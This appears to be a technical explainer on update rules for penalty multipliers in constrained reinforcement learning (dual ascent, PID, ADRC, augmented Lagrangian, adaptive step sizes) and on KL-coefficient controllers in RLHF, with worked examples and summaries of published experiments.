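A small test by Li and colleagues fits the formula. A model chose between two answers whose costs differed by 1, with β = 0.05 and a multiplier step size of 0.6. At the solution, the higher-cost answer has a probability of 0.3, so the variance of the cost is 0.21 and the loop gain is 0.6 × 0.21 / 0.05, or about 2.5. Plain multiplier updates failed to converge. The model didn't settle between these updates, but the gain also exceeds the limit of 1 that applies when the model and multiplier update simultaneously.

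Entropy regularisation, the bonus for randomness that Müller and colleagues used in their 2024 algorithm, creates the same trade-off outside language models. Lu and colleagues show that a bonus of strength τ makes the best policy for each λ unique. Their largest permitted step size for λ is proportional to τ, as it was to β above. But the bonus also moves the solution away from the best policy, so a more accurate answer requires a smaller τ, and therefore smaller steps and more updates. With one policy update for each multiplier update, their best bound on the number of updates grows about elevenfold each time the permitted error halves. If the learner nearly settles before each change in λ, the bound grows about fourfold.

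In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested regularisation on a synthetic task. The last iterate was stable with regularisation and oscillated more without it.

### Two stable behaviours at the same penalty

The exact formula for π_λ gives one settled response for each λ. A neural network can't choose its probabilities freely, so it may have more than one settled response at the same λ. When the penalty is high, a walking robot might earn more reward by crawling, but if every gait in between makes it fall over, small improvements never lead from walking to crawling. A learner can also get stuck because it has stopped trying the alternative and so has no evidence that it now scores better.

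Suppose a learner playing A switches to B only when λ exceeds 1.5, and switches back only when λ drops below 0.5. Between these values, its behaviour depends on its history, an effect known as hysteresis. With the cost limit at 1, the overseer raises λ to 1.5 while the learner plays A, then lowers it to 0.5 while the learner plays B, and the cycle repeats forever. Engineers call this alternation of slow drifts and sudden jumps a relaxation oscillation.

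With α = 0.01, the learner plays A for about 33 updates and then B for about 100. With α = 0.001, these spells last about 333 and 1,000 updates, but λ still moves between 0.5 and 1.5. The average cost is 1 in both cases. Slowing the overseer therefore lengthens each unsafe spell and raises its total excess cost from about 100 to about 1,000. A run can also look settled for hundreds of updates while the learner plays B, although a steadily falling λ shows that it isn't.

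The proof requires the learner to settle at the same response to each λ wherever it starts, and that condition fails here. The cycle occurs only if the cost limit lies between the costs of the two behaviours. If both costs were below the limit, λ would fall to zero and stay there.

Cutting α tenfold helps to distinguish relaxation oscillation from the other causes of oscillation. If the learner settles between updates, the results are as follows:

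| Cause of the oscillation | Swing in λ | Swing in cost | Length of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop gain between 1 and 10 | vanishes | vanishes | no cycle remains |
| Best policy is a mixture | shrinks tenfold | unchanged | unchanged |
| Two stable behaviours | unchanged | unchanged | ten times longer |

The evidence for relaxation oscillation in penalty training is theoretical. Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, proved that hysteresis can occur in a model of two learners, each with two actions. They varied the temperature, which sets how randomly a learner acts. In one example, the first learner chose its first action 5% of the time at a temperature of about 1. After the temperature rose past a critical point and returned to 1, the learner chose that action 99.7% of the time. *The RL Perceptron* (2023) analyses a solvable model of policy learning in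 which the number of resting points depends on the sizes of the reward and the penalty.

None of these studies measured hysteresis or relaxation oscillation in a trained agent whose penalty moved up and down. The robot that alternated between walking and lying down might be an example, but similar jumps would occur if the best policy were a mixture of the two behaviours. Spoor and colleagues trained a new policy from scratch for each value of λ, so their fixed-weight experiments can't show whether an agent's history matters. In their task where a simulated robot runs under a speed limit, the fixed weight they chose for a cost limit of 400 gave an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428 over ten runs. Two distinct behaviours could cause such a wide spread, but so could ordinary differences in how well each run learned.

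A direct test would be to follow one agent while slowly raising λ and then lowering it, and to repeat the sweep at slower speeds. If the agent has a single settled response that varies continuously with λ, its cost at each λ would be nearly the same in both directions once the sweep was slow enough. If it has two stable behaviours, it would switch at a higher λ on the way up than on the way down, however slow the sweep.

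## Update rules that react faster without oscillating

Dual ascent has one setting, the step size α. A small α lets violations build up, and a large α makes the multiplier λ oscillate. A designer can ease this tradeoff by changing the form of the update rule as well as its step size.

### Integral and proportional control

Control engineers call dual ascent "integral control" because λ is a constant times the running total of past excesses. So λ depends on past costs and hardly at all on the current one.

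Proportional control adds a term that depends only on the present excess. If I is the running total, the combined rule is:

λ = K_I · I + K_P · (J_C − d)

The constants K_I and K_P are called gains, and K_I is the α of the earlier sections. In the worked example with one learner parameter, where u is the excess cost, λ now changes at the rate αu + K_P · du/dt. Substituting this into the learner's equation gives:

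d²u/dt² + η(h + K_P) · du/dt + ηα · u = 0

The proportional gain K_P adds directly to the curvature h, which supplies the friction. To avoid oscillation, α must now be at most η(h + K_P)²/4, so K_P = 3 raises the limit from 0.025 to 0.4. Stooke and colleagues derived the version for many parameters, where the extra friction is never negative and acts along the direction in which the cost changes fastest.

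With α = 0.4, the worked example behaves as follows if the proportional term always uses the current cost:

| Proportional gain K_P | Highest λ | Lowest x (limit 0.2) | Net violation | Gross violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.01, at step 10 | −0.30 | 2 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 1.55, at step 6 | −0.01 | 2 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 2.40, at the start | 0.17 | 2 | 2.3 |

The net violation stays at 2 because the proportional term vanishes once the cost reaches its limit. The integral term must then supply the entire right multiplier, 0.8, and it can grow only through violations. But the swings almost disappear, and the gross violation falls by three quarters. The rule also responds better when the learner finds a more profitable way to run up cost. In the earlier test, where the right multiplier jumps from 0.8 to 1.3, the largest excess is 0.10 instead of 0.21, and λ overshoots by 0.02 instead of 0.31.

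Proportional control can't replace the integral term. With K_P = 3 and no integral term, the cost would settle at 0.4, because λ would stay above zero only while the cost exceeded its limit.

The main drawback is noise. If the measured cost has a random error of 0.1, the proportional term moves λ by 0.3 in the same round, while the integral term moves it by 0.04. Stooke and colleagues therefore smoothed the proportional signal with a moving average that gave the newest measurement a weight of 5%. This reduces independent noise by 84%. The average lags by 19 rounds, which is short compared with their training runs of about 3,000 rounds. But in the worked example, where a swing lasts 31 steps, the same smoothing would remove about 95% of the added friction.

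Momentum, a common way to speed up the training of neural networks, has the opposite effect to proportional control. It keeps λ moving in the direction of its recent changes, which adds lag. If the overseer in the example acts on a running average that gives each new violation a weight of 10%, the swings at α = 0.4 grow by about 2% per step instead of shrinking by 3%. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, found in theory and in experiments that momentum doesn't eliminate the oscillations of dual ascent. Their proportional-integral rule, νPI, reliably stabilised the multiplier.

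### The PID rule

Stooke and colleagues added a third term, based on how fast the cost is rising. Engineers call the combination PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative. After each round of training data, the overseer measures the cost J_C and makes five calculations:

1. The excess: Δ ← J_C − d
2. The rise since the previous measurement, ignoring falls: ∂ ← max(0, J_C − J_prev)
3. The running total, with a floor at zero: I ← max(0, I + Δ)
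4. The multiplier: λ ← max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)
5. The stored cost for the next round: J_prev ← J_C

With K_P = K_D = 0, this is dual ascent. Suppose K_P is 0.1, K_I and K_D are both 0.01, the limit is 25, and I is 100. If the cost rises from 30 to 40, the excess is 15 and I becomes 115, so λ = 1.5 + 1.15 + 0.1 = 2.75. If the cost then drops to 20, I falls only to 110, but the proportional term turns negative and λ drops to 0.6. With the integral term alone, λ would have been 1.15 and then 1.10.

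The derivative term slows the learner when it moves towards higher cost. In the worked example with small steps, it divides the cost's rate of increase by 1 + ηK_D, so K_D = 10 would halve that rate. Because step 2 ignores falling costs, the learner can still reduce its cost at full speed. Applying the term in both directions would slow the learner throughout and make the pair more likely to oscillate. Stooke and colleagues also warn that derivative control may be prone to instability. To limit noise, they smoothed this signal too and compared costs 15 rounds apart.

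The learner then follows the gradient:

(∇J_R − λ∇J_C) / (1 + λ)

This is the division by 1 + λ from the earlier discussion of windup. It gives the cost gradient a weight of λ/(1 + λ), which in the numerical example is 73% when λ is 2.75 and 38% when λ is 0.6. Stooke and colleagues trained separate critics for reward and cost, because a single critic of reward minus λ times cost would go out of date whenever λ jumped.

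They also addressed the dependence on units. If all rewards become ten times larger, so does the right multiplier, and every gain must grow by the same factor. They multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to that of the cost gradient, so that reward and cost have equal influence at λ = 1. In one navigation task with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10, the training curves were nearly identical with this adjustment and differed greatly without it.

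### What the 2020 experiments found

Stooke and colleagues tested their rule on Safety Gym tasks with a simple point-like robot, a car, and a four-legged robot with 12 joints. They chose the gains by hand and trained the robots with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy.

In four tasks, they varied K_I over several orders of magnitude and tried each value with K_P at 0, 0.25 and 1, averaging four runs per setting. Adding proportional control reduced the gross violation in all four tasks when K_I was below 0.1. Above 0.1, the fast integral term dominated. On a hard navigation task for the four-legged robot, proportional control reduced most cost oscillations to the level of the noise whenever K_I was above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high up to a K_I of about 0.1. Dual ascent could not achieve some combinations of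 high reward and low violation at any step size they tried.

Faster integral control had already removed the cost oscillations on that task, but at the price of lower returns. To find out why, the researchers compared three overseers on a button-pressing task with a cost limit of 200:

| Overseer | Cost | Multiplier | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integral, K_I = 0.001 | oscillated | varied slowly | high |
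| Integral, K_I = 0.1 | no oscillation | slammed between its extremes | reduced |
| Proportional-integral, K_I = 0.001 | mostly steady | relatively steady | high |

With the fast integral overseer, the policy alternated between rounds of almost entirely reducing cost and rounds of almost entirely pursuing reward. With proportional control, it learned about reward in every round. This supports the earlier explanation that the cost oscillations vanished because a faster overseer moves the swings from the cost into the multiplier.

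Derivative control prevented overshoot in further tests. In one, the cost limit rose from 10 to 35 partway through training, and the derivative term made the cost climb more gradually to the new limit. The evidence for all these effects is consistent across tasks, but four runs per setting are few for such noisy training.

### Squared penalties in the learner's objective

To reduce oscillation, Platt and Barr used a squared penalty, (c/2)(J_C − d)², which is the basis of the augmented Lagrangian method from 1969. The penalty's gradient is c(J_C − d)∇J_C, the same as if the overseer had added c(J_C − d) to λ. For a single limit on average cost, the squared penalty therefore pushes the learner in the same direction as a proportional gain of c. Stooke and colleagues object that the squared penalty adds a curvature term that may be negative, but their own equations contain the same term because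 their λ already includes the proportional part.

The two methods differ when the learner makes many updates between changes to λ. A proportional term stays at its last measured value, while a squared penalty changes with the policy. This matters for the learner in the previous section that had to mix policy A, with a cost of 4, and policy B, with a cost of 0, to average 1. Under any fixed λ other than 1, that learner chose only A or only B. With a squared penalty on its average cost, the probability of A at which it settles becomes:

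p = 1/4 + (1 − λ)/(4c)

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. The jump becomes a smooth slope, and at λ = 1 the learner plays A exactly a quarter of the time. With c = 0.5, λ settles near the solution for any α below 1.

*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the squared penalty to each action's expected cost. Its policies start from random noise and refine it into an action in several steps, guided by the slope of the Lagrangian. That slope is irregular early in training and shifts whenever λ does. The squared penalty smooths it by adding curvature near the cost limit. The penalty can change the optimal policy when that policy must mix actions with different costs, although Cheng, Yuan and colleagues state that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged at the right multiplier. In the two-policy example,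 a squared penalty of strength 0.1 on each choice moves the point where A and B score the same from λ = 1 to λ = 0.9, and the learner still jumps between them at that point.

Squared penalties are also useful when a limit must hold in every state, not just on average. One multiplier for all states is too strict in safe states and too lenient in dangerous ones, so some methods train a network that outputs a separate λ for each state. Ordinary dual ascent makes such networks oscillate badly. An overshoot in one state spreads to similar states, and training on newly visited states can erase penalties that are still needed in other states.

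Jiaming Zhang, Yujie Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, stabilise the network in two ways. A squared penalty of strength ρ responds to violations while λ is still catching up. The overseer also calculates a target for each state x and trains the network to match it:

target(x) = max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

F(x) is the expected discounted number of future violations starting from x. The usual method instead moves the network's parameters along a gradient, which can change λ(x) by more or less than dual ascent prescribes. When violations remain large, the overseer raises ρ by 1% at a time, up to 5.

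The researchers tested this method on eight simulated robot tasks, with five runs each. Averaged over the tasks, it had the best combination of return and cost. PID control and an earlier augmented Lagrangian method reduced oscillations but often lowered return. When the researchers switched the multiplier network back to gradient updates, training oscillated more. The learned multipliers also made physical sense. As the robot sped up and needed more room to brake, λ rose in the area around each obstacle.

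Even this method keeps λ slow. It updates the multiplier network only once every 200 policy steps, with a learning rate a tenth of the policy's, because the target is meaningful only if the policy has nearly settled. The squared penalty provides the fast response between those updates. The convergence proof assumes that the policy settles completely and that the problem is convex, which neural network policies don't guarantee.

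### Step sizes that depend on the multiplier

A high λ makes the learner's objective more sharply curved, because λ multiplies the curvature of the cost. A step size that suits a small λ may therefore be too large for a high one. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues, 2024) showed this with fixed multipliers on a task where a simulated car had to run under a cost limit. At λ = 1, a step size of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003, and at λ = 5 the reverse was true.

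They therefore let the learner's step size η fall as λ rises, using one of two formulas:

η = 0.001 / (λ + 3) or η = 0.015 / (λ + 6)²

As λ goes from 0 to 5, the first formula lowers η from 0.00033 to 0.000125, and the second lowers it from 0.00042 to 0.00012. The multiplier follows the PID rule, so the method complements PID control. The method also resembles the division by 1 + λ, which for plain gradient steps amounts to dividing the step size by that factor.

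On two of four tasks, both formulas beat all four constant step sizes that the researchers tried, and on the other two they matched the best one. The same constants worked on every task. To test robustness, the researchers multiplied the step sizes on the car task by eight factors between 0.2 and 4, with five runs each and a cost limit of 10:

| Learner's step size | Mean return over the eight settings | Mean cost | Settings that met the limit |
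|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 514 | 9.0 | 5 of 8 |
| First formula | 529 | 11.0 | 4 of 8 |
| Second formula | 531 | 9.9 | 5 of 8 |

The formulas made the return less sensitive to tuning, reducing its standard deviation across settings from 41 to about 15. But they didn't make the learner more likely to meet its limit, and part of the extra return may have come from running at a higher cost.

### Disturbance rejection and moving limits

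PID control still needs three gains, and values that work well in one task may work poorly in another. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Mingxu Zhang, Huicheng Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), an engineering method from the 1990s. ADRC treats everything other than λ that moves the cost, including noise and the learner's progress, as a single unknown disturbance. An observer, a small running calculation, estimates this disturbance from recent changes in the cost, and the overseer adjusts λ to cancel it.

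The overseer also replaces the fixed cost limit d with a moving one, r(t), which starts at the learner's present cost and approaches d smoothly. Suppose the cost is initially 75 and steady, d is 25, and the tightening rate is 0.1 per update. Then r is about 62 after 10 updates and 27 after 50. The running total includes only the excess over r, so early violations cause much less windup. But the moving limit allows a total excess over d of 2(75 − 25)/0.1 = 1,000.

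Written out in full, the method is PID control around the moving limit, with a small correction for the curvature of r. The designer chooses two constants, k_p and k_d, and the observer's speed ω links the three gains:

- K_P = k_p + ωk_d
- K_I = ωk_p
- K_D = k_d + ω

The algorithm calculates a lower bound on ω from the costs it observes, so the gains adapt to the task.

The researchers compared the three rules with four training algorithms on two tasks, a car pushing a box and a racing car driving to a goal. PPO and TRPO learn only from newly collected data, while DDPG and TD3 also reuse old data. The table gives the percentage of training in which the cost was above its limit of 25:

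| Training algorithm | Box: dual ascent | Box: PID | Box: ADRC | Racing: dual ascent | Racing: PID | Racing: ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC had the lowest percentage in every case, but with DDPG and TD3 it made little difference on the racing task. Results also varied widely between runs. For PPO on the racing task, the standard deviation was 22 percentage points with ADRC and 25 with PID.

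Much of the benefit seems to come from the moving limit. In a separate test with PPO on the racing task, the full method was over the limit 33% of the time, compared with 79% for PID. Removing the moving limit raised the full method's rate to 65%, while removing only the observer's adaptive gain raised it to 54%. Increasing the tightening rate from 0.1 to 0.25 also raised it, from 33% to 63%.

Larger gains may explain part of the remaining difference. The PID rule in these tests used K_I = K_D = 0.01. With the constants chosen for ADRC, an ω of 1 would give a K_I ten times as large and a K_D about a hundred times as large. Comparing ADRC with PID at those gains would show how much the observer contributes.

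### Calculating the multiplier directly

Yu and colleagues use an overseer that searches, in each update, for the multiplier λ that is best for the current policy, so λ needs no step size. To avoid the abrupt switching described in the first section, they add a quadratic term and a measure of how much the cost varies between episodes, which together make the best λ change smoothly with the cost. The objective then has a single best λ, which the overseer finds by ternary search, repeatedly narrowing the range of possible values by a third.

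Since λ no longer has to accumulate violations, it can rise while the cost is still below its limit. This could prevent some of the violations that dual ascent needs to learn the right penalty. But the smoothing also changes where training settles, so the final policy may exceed the cost limit or earn less reward than it could. Yu and colleagues bound both the excess cost and the lost reward for policies stored in a table.

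### A comparison over eight tasks

Favourable results for most of these rules come from their inventors. Spoor and colleagues, who didn't propose a new rule, compared PID control with dual ascent and fixed weights in 2,480 training runs. They used the fixed-weight runs described in the first section to trace each task's return–cost frontier, which is the highest return available at each level of cost. A slightly tighter cost limit reduces return much more where the frontier is steep than where it is flat. The steepness often varied within a task, so they tested every rule at two cost limits per task.

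No rule was best in every case. Dual ascent kept average cost at the end of training within the limit in 12 of the 16 cases, while PID control and the fixed weights each did so in 9. Both dual ascent and PID control met the limit in six cases, and PID control had the higher return in four of those.

| Task and cost limit | Right multiplier | Dual ascent: cost | Dual ascent: return | PID: cost | PID: return |
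|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPush1, 25 | 0.73 | 25.4 | 4.4 | 20.4 | 5.5 |
| PointCircle1, 25 | 0.80 | 19.9 | 41.8 | 23.4 | 46.1 |
| PointGoal1, 25 | 2.31 | 25.5 | 22.8 | 30.8 | 24.7 |
| PointGoal1, 10 | 4.67 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 27.5 | 22.3 |
| PointButton1, 10 | 7.95 | 7.8 | 0.5 | 15.6 | 3.8 |

PID's worst result was on PointGoal1, where a robot drives to a goal past hazards. With a cost limit of 10, dual ascent ended at 9.06 and PID at 27.47.

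PID failed here because its gains were too small. Spoor and colleagues set K_P and K_I to 0.0001 in all tasks, with no derivative term. The step size for dual ascent was 0.035, or 350 times K_I. On PointGoal1, λ had to rise from 1 to about 4.67. By the accounting identity, dual ascent needs a total excess of about 105 for this, which takes six rounds at an excess of 17.5 per round. PID needs about 36,700, or an average excess of 21 in each of the 1,750 training rounds. The proportional term hardly helped, since an excess of 17.5 added less than 0.002 to λ.

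The study therefore compared dual ascent with a very slow integral controller. The controller's slowness did little harm where the right multiplier was close to the starting value of 1, as on PointCircle1. The two largest misses relative to the limit were in the two cases where the right multiplier was highest.

Spoor and colleagues say they chose the most common practical setting and that a wider search would be informative. Jiaming Zhang and colleagues nevertheless cite an earlier version of the study as evidence that PID often fails to beat dual ascent. In the disturbance-rejection experiments, however, PID spent less of training over the limit than dual ascent in seven of eight comparisons, with K_P a thousand times and K_I a hundred times larger than in Spoor's study. Those experiments used different tasks and measured violations during training rather than final cost, so they don't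 settle which rule is better.

### Reading the curves of λ and cost

Plotting λ and cost against training time can help diagnose a badly set overseer. If λ peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the cost, the integral term is too strong for the available friction. Adding proportional control is usually a better first remedy than slowing the overseer, because it shortens the lag and doesn't increase the total violation needed to raise λ. In the worked example, setting K_P = 3 reduces the lag for a 31-step swing from a quarter of a cycle to about a tenth.

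If λ stays at its cap while the cost remains above the limit, either the cap is too low or the learner can't find a policy within the limit. If λ is high and falling slowly while the cost is far below the limit, the likely cause is windup. If λ is still climbing steadily when training ends and the cost is too high, the integral gain is probably too small. If λ stays at zero, the limit isn't restricting the learner, so the run is a poor test of the update rule. Stooke and colleagues checked for this by also training without any penalty and confirming that the robots then broke every limit used in the experiments.

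Jitter is a rapid change in λ from round to round without a regular cycle. It usually comes from noise in the measured cost, which a large K_P or K_I passes on to the penalty. Plotting λ/(1 + λ), the weight of the cost in the learner's update, shows whether the jitter matters. A change in λ from 20 to 30 barely alters this weight, while a change from 0 to 2 raises it from 0% to 67%. Measuring the cost over more episodes in each round reduces the noise without the lag that smoothing adds, but it takes more data per round.

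## The KL coefficient in RLHF

The KL coefficient β sets how much extra reward a language model must earn to justify each unit of divergence from its reference model. For an answer y to a prompt x, training uses the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here r is the reward model's score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used this reward to train versions of GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. The penalty limits exploitation of the reward model and keeps some randomness in the answers. It was also part of the goal in these tasks, because the human judges rated style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. Without the penalty, one model wrote strings of words such as "easily easily easily".

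### Why early RLHF aimed at a KL value

Models that Ziegler and colleagues trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, the researchers therefore chose the KL in advance and let a controller adjust β. Their targets were 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text. (A nat is the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural.)

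The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward. Let t = 1/β, and suppose the model settles at each t. Raising t by a small amount dt raises the average reward by Var(r)·dt, by the same derivation that gave the response of cost to λ two sections ago. At the settled response, one more unit of KL is worth exactly β units of reward, so KL rises by t·Var(r)·dt. If the variance stays constant, adding up these increments from t = 0 gives:

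KL = Var(r) / (2β²)

Doubling all rewards without changing β therefore quadruples the KL. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model to have a variance of 1 on the reference model's answers. With that variance, a KL of 6 nats would require a β of about 0.29 in this idealised case, and a KL of 10 nats would require about 0.22.

The formula is exact if the reference model's rewards are normally distributed, and approximately correct for any reward distribution when β is large. It fails once the model gives almost all its probability to the highest-reward answers. With two equally likely answers, for example, KL cannot exceed 0.69, however small β is.

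### Divergence from the previous policy

PPO can also use a KL target, but to limit how far the policy moves from the one that collected the current batch of data. It makes several passes over each batch, then collects the next with the updated policy, so the measured divergence starts again at zero. In RLHF, the reference model stays fixed, so the divergence from it can accumulate throughout training.

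Small policy updates can add up to a large KL divergence from the original policy. Suppose the policy is a bell curve of fixed width and every update moves it the same distance in the same direction, with a KL of 0.01 between the policies before and after each update. KL grows with the square of the distance, so after 25 updates the divergence from the original policy is 25² × 0.01 = 6.25.

RLHF with PPO usually limits both divergences. Hugging Face's current *PPO Trainer* logs them under separate names and warns users that they are not the same.

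### PPO's doubling and halving rule

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted an adjustable β because the best value can change even within one problem as training proceeds. After each policy update, their rule compares the measured KL with a target:

- If KL is more than 1.5 times the target, double β.
- If KL is less than the target divided by 1.5, halve β.

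Between these bounds, β stays the same. The new value applies to the next policy update.

For small policy updates, KL is again proportional to 1/β². The expected gain grows in proportion to the size δ of the step, while KL grows with δ². Maximising aδ − βbδ² gives δ = a/(2βb), and therefore a KL of a²/(4bβ²). Doubling β then cuts KL to a quarter, which can carry it right across the permitted range:

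| Update | KL as a multiple of the target | Change in β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | doubles |
| 2 | 0.4 | halves |
| 3 | 1.6 | doubles |
| 4 | 0.4 | halves |

This cycle repeats forever whenever KL starts between 1.5 and 2.67 times the target. If KL starts between 2.67 and 6 times the target, doubling β once brings it into the range. Multiplying or dividing β by 1.41 instead of 2 would prevent the cycle, because each adjustment would change KL by a factor of 2, which is less than the factor of 2.25 that the range spans.

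For PPO the cycle does little harm. The two KL values average exactly the target, and changes in the learning problem may end the cycle. Schulman and colleagues report that large deviations from the target were rare and that the algorithm was not very sensitive to the constants 1.5 and 2.

In tests on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs per task, the adaptive penalty scored 0.68 to 0.74, depending on its target, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Fixed penalties scored 0.62 to 0.72, so adapting β helped only slightly. Clipping scored highest, at 0.82. It removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, here 20%.

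Clipping later became the standard form of PPO. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, proved that clipping has exactly the same gradient as a KL penalty whose coefficient varies by sample and jumps at the boundary of the permitted range. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) still uses the doubling rule, with a target of 0.02 and β kept between 0.01 and 5.

### A controller that moves β by at most 2%

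For the divergence from a fixed reference model, Ziegler and colleagues used a gentler rule:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β · (1 + 0.1e)

Each update changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. β changes by the full 2% whenever KL is more than 20% from its target, so it rises as fast when KL is 1.3 times the target as when it is 30 times.

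Ziegler and colleagues call this a "log-space proportional controller", but in the terms of the previous section it is integral control. Writing K for the gain of 0.1 and taking logarithms gives:

log β_{t+1} = log β_t + log(1 + K·e_t) ≈ log β_t + K·e_t

log β is therefore a running total of past relative errors. The rule is dual ascent with log β in place of λ and with a limit on each step.

Suppose the model settles after every update and KL is proportional to 1/β². Close to the target, an error of e raises log β by 0.1e, which lowers log KL by 0.2e. The error therefore shrinks by about a fifth per update, without overshooting. If KL starts at twice the target, it takes 13 updates to come within 20% of the target and another 13 to come within 1%.

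The loop gain is 2K for any β. With ordinary dual ascent on β, the gain would be 2α times the KL target divided by β, so rescaling the reward could make a stable controller oscillate. Updating log β using the relative error avoids this. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power-converter circuits, also adjusts log β but uses the absolute error in KL, so its loop gain still depends on the target.

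A real language model doesn't settle between updates. Under the rule from the section on oscillation, the learner must be at least four times as fast as the overseer to avoid swings. With a loop gain of 0.2, the model would have to close 80% of its remaining gap in each update. A large network taking a few small steps per batch is unlikely to do that, and Ziegler and colleagues found their models still well short of the best possible reward after two million answers. KL should therefore overshoot its target, though the swings should die out with a gain this low.

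Overshoot is more likely at the start of training. The model begins as a copy of the reference model, so KL is zero and β falls by 2% per update until KL reaches 80% of its target. If that takes 100 updates, β drops to 13% of its starting value, and restoring it takes another 102 updates at the maximum increase of 2% per update. This is the windup problem again, except that the penalty is now too weak rather than too strong. Limiting the error to 0.2 makes the problem much milder, since an unlimited error of −1 would cut β by 10% per update.

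### The horizon setting in software libraries

Many libraries write the gain as n/horizon, where n is usually the number of answers in the batch. OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* shows the usual form:

β ← β · (1 + e · n / horizon)

At its maximum rate, the controller doubles β after a number of answers equal to about 3.5 times the horizon. Batch size changes how many updates this takes but hardly affects how many answers it takes. The table compares the original controller with the settings in version 0.11 of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* and in *Config Explanation*, the documentation for verl, another widely used library. Both libraries set the horizon to 10,000.

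| Settings | Answers per update | Gain | Largest change in β per update | Updates to double β | Answers to double β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style tasks | 1,024 | 0.1 | 2% | 35 | 35,800 |
| Hugging Face, version 0.11 | 128 | 0.0128 | 0.26% | 271 | 34,700 |
| verl | 1,024 | 0.1024 | 2.05% | 34 | 35,000 |

With the smaller batch, the error near the target shrinks by only 2.6% per update for a settled model. The model then needs to close only about 10% of its gap per update to avoid swings.

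A horizon that works in one library can be wrong for another. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* requires the user to choose both the target and the horizon. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.data.llm.utils* sets n to the number of KL values the controller receives, and the accompanying text-generation class supplies one average per batch. With a horizon of 10,000, doubling β would then take about 34,700 batches, so β would be effectively fixed.

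Targets don't transfer reliably either. PyTorch's class averages KL over tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while Ziegler and colleagues measured it over a whole continuation of 24 tokens. Their target of 6 nats is 0.25 nats per token at that length, but would be only 0.006 per token in a 1,000-token answer.

### Current practice

By 2026, most developers had stopped adjusting β during training. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert describes modern practice as using a small fixed coefficient or, in many recipes for reasoning models, no KL penalty at all.

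Library defaults fit this description. Hugging Face has moved its PPO trainer to an experimental module and replaced the adaptive controller with a fixed coefficient of 0.05. The verl library still includes the controller but turns off both the KL penalty and the adaptation by default. Thinking Machines sets the coefficient to zero by default in its training service Tinker and suggests that users who want a penalty start at 0.05. An example in the OpenRLHF library uses a coefficient of only 0.00001, although the library's *Common CLI Options* still include a KL target and horizon.

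One reason for the change is that a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs a test is harder to exploit than a reward model, so keeping the policy near the reference model matters less. The penalty also slows learning. Lambert reports that GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, was trained without the penalty to speed up improvement, and that recent Kimi models use neither a penalty nor a reference model. In TMax, a recipe for training agents to use a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered reward, and they set β to zero.

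Training agents has also made it more important to limit the other divergence, between the policy being trained and the policy that generated the data. An agent may take 20 or more turns to finish a task, and the learner may be updated before the task ends. The software that generates text can also assign it slightly different probabilities than the training software does. In TMax, training was stable below 5 turns, and instability grew beyond 10. A penalty towards the original model doesn't address this mismatch, so newer methods ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the generating and training policies. PPO limited the same kind of divergence in 2017.

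A fixed β removes the feedback loop, and so any oscillation between β and KL, but KL may again end at different values in different runs. Even without a penalty, KL does not necessarily grow without limit. Lambert shows a run of about a million episodes with β at zero in which KL rose and then fluctuated while reward improved. This was a single run with a checkable reward, so it is weak evidence about training with reward models. For reward models, the verl documentation describes a trade-off: larger coefficients limit exploitation of the reward but also reduce exploration.

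### SAFE

*SAFE* (Maity, 2026) argues that a KL controller can react wrongly to measurement errors. An estimate of KL from a finite sample can be negative, even though true KL never is. An adaptive controller responds to a negative estimate by weakening the penalty, as if the policy had room to move further from the reference model. In one run with a standard KL penalty, the estimate rose from −0.09 to 2.89 within 150 steps, and reward fell from 0.71 to 0.41.

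SAFE replaces the coefficient with a threshold τ. It applies no penalty while a moving average of the KL estimate stays below τ. Above τ, the penalty grows with the square of the excess. The penalty is also stronger when the model's answers become less random. A PID controller raises τ when reward improves by more than 0.001 per step, which lets the model move further from the reference model, and lowers τ otherwise. SAFE also trains two critics and favours the lower of their estimates, which reduces the influence of chance overestimates.

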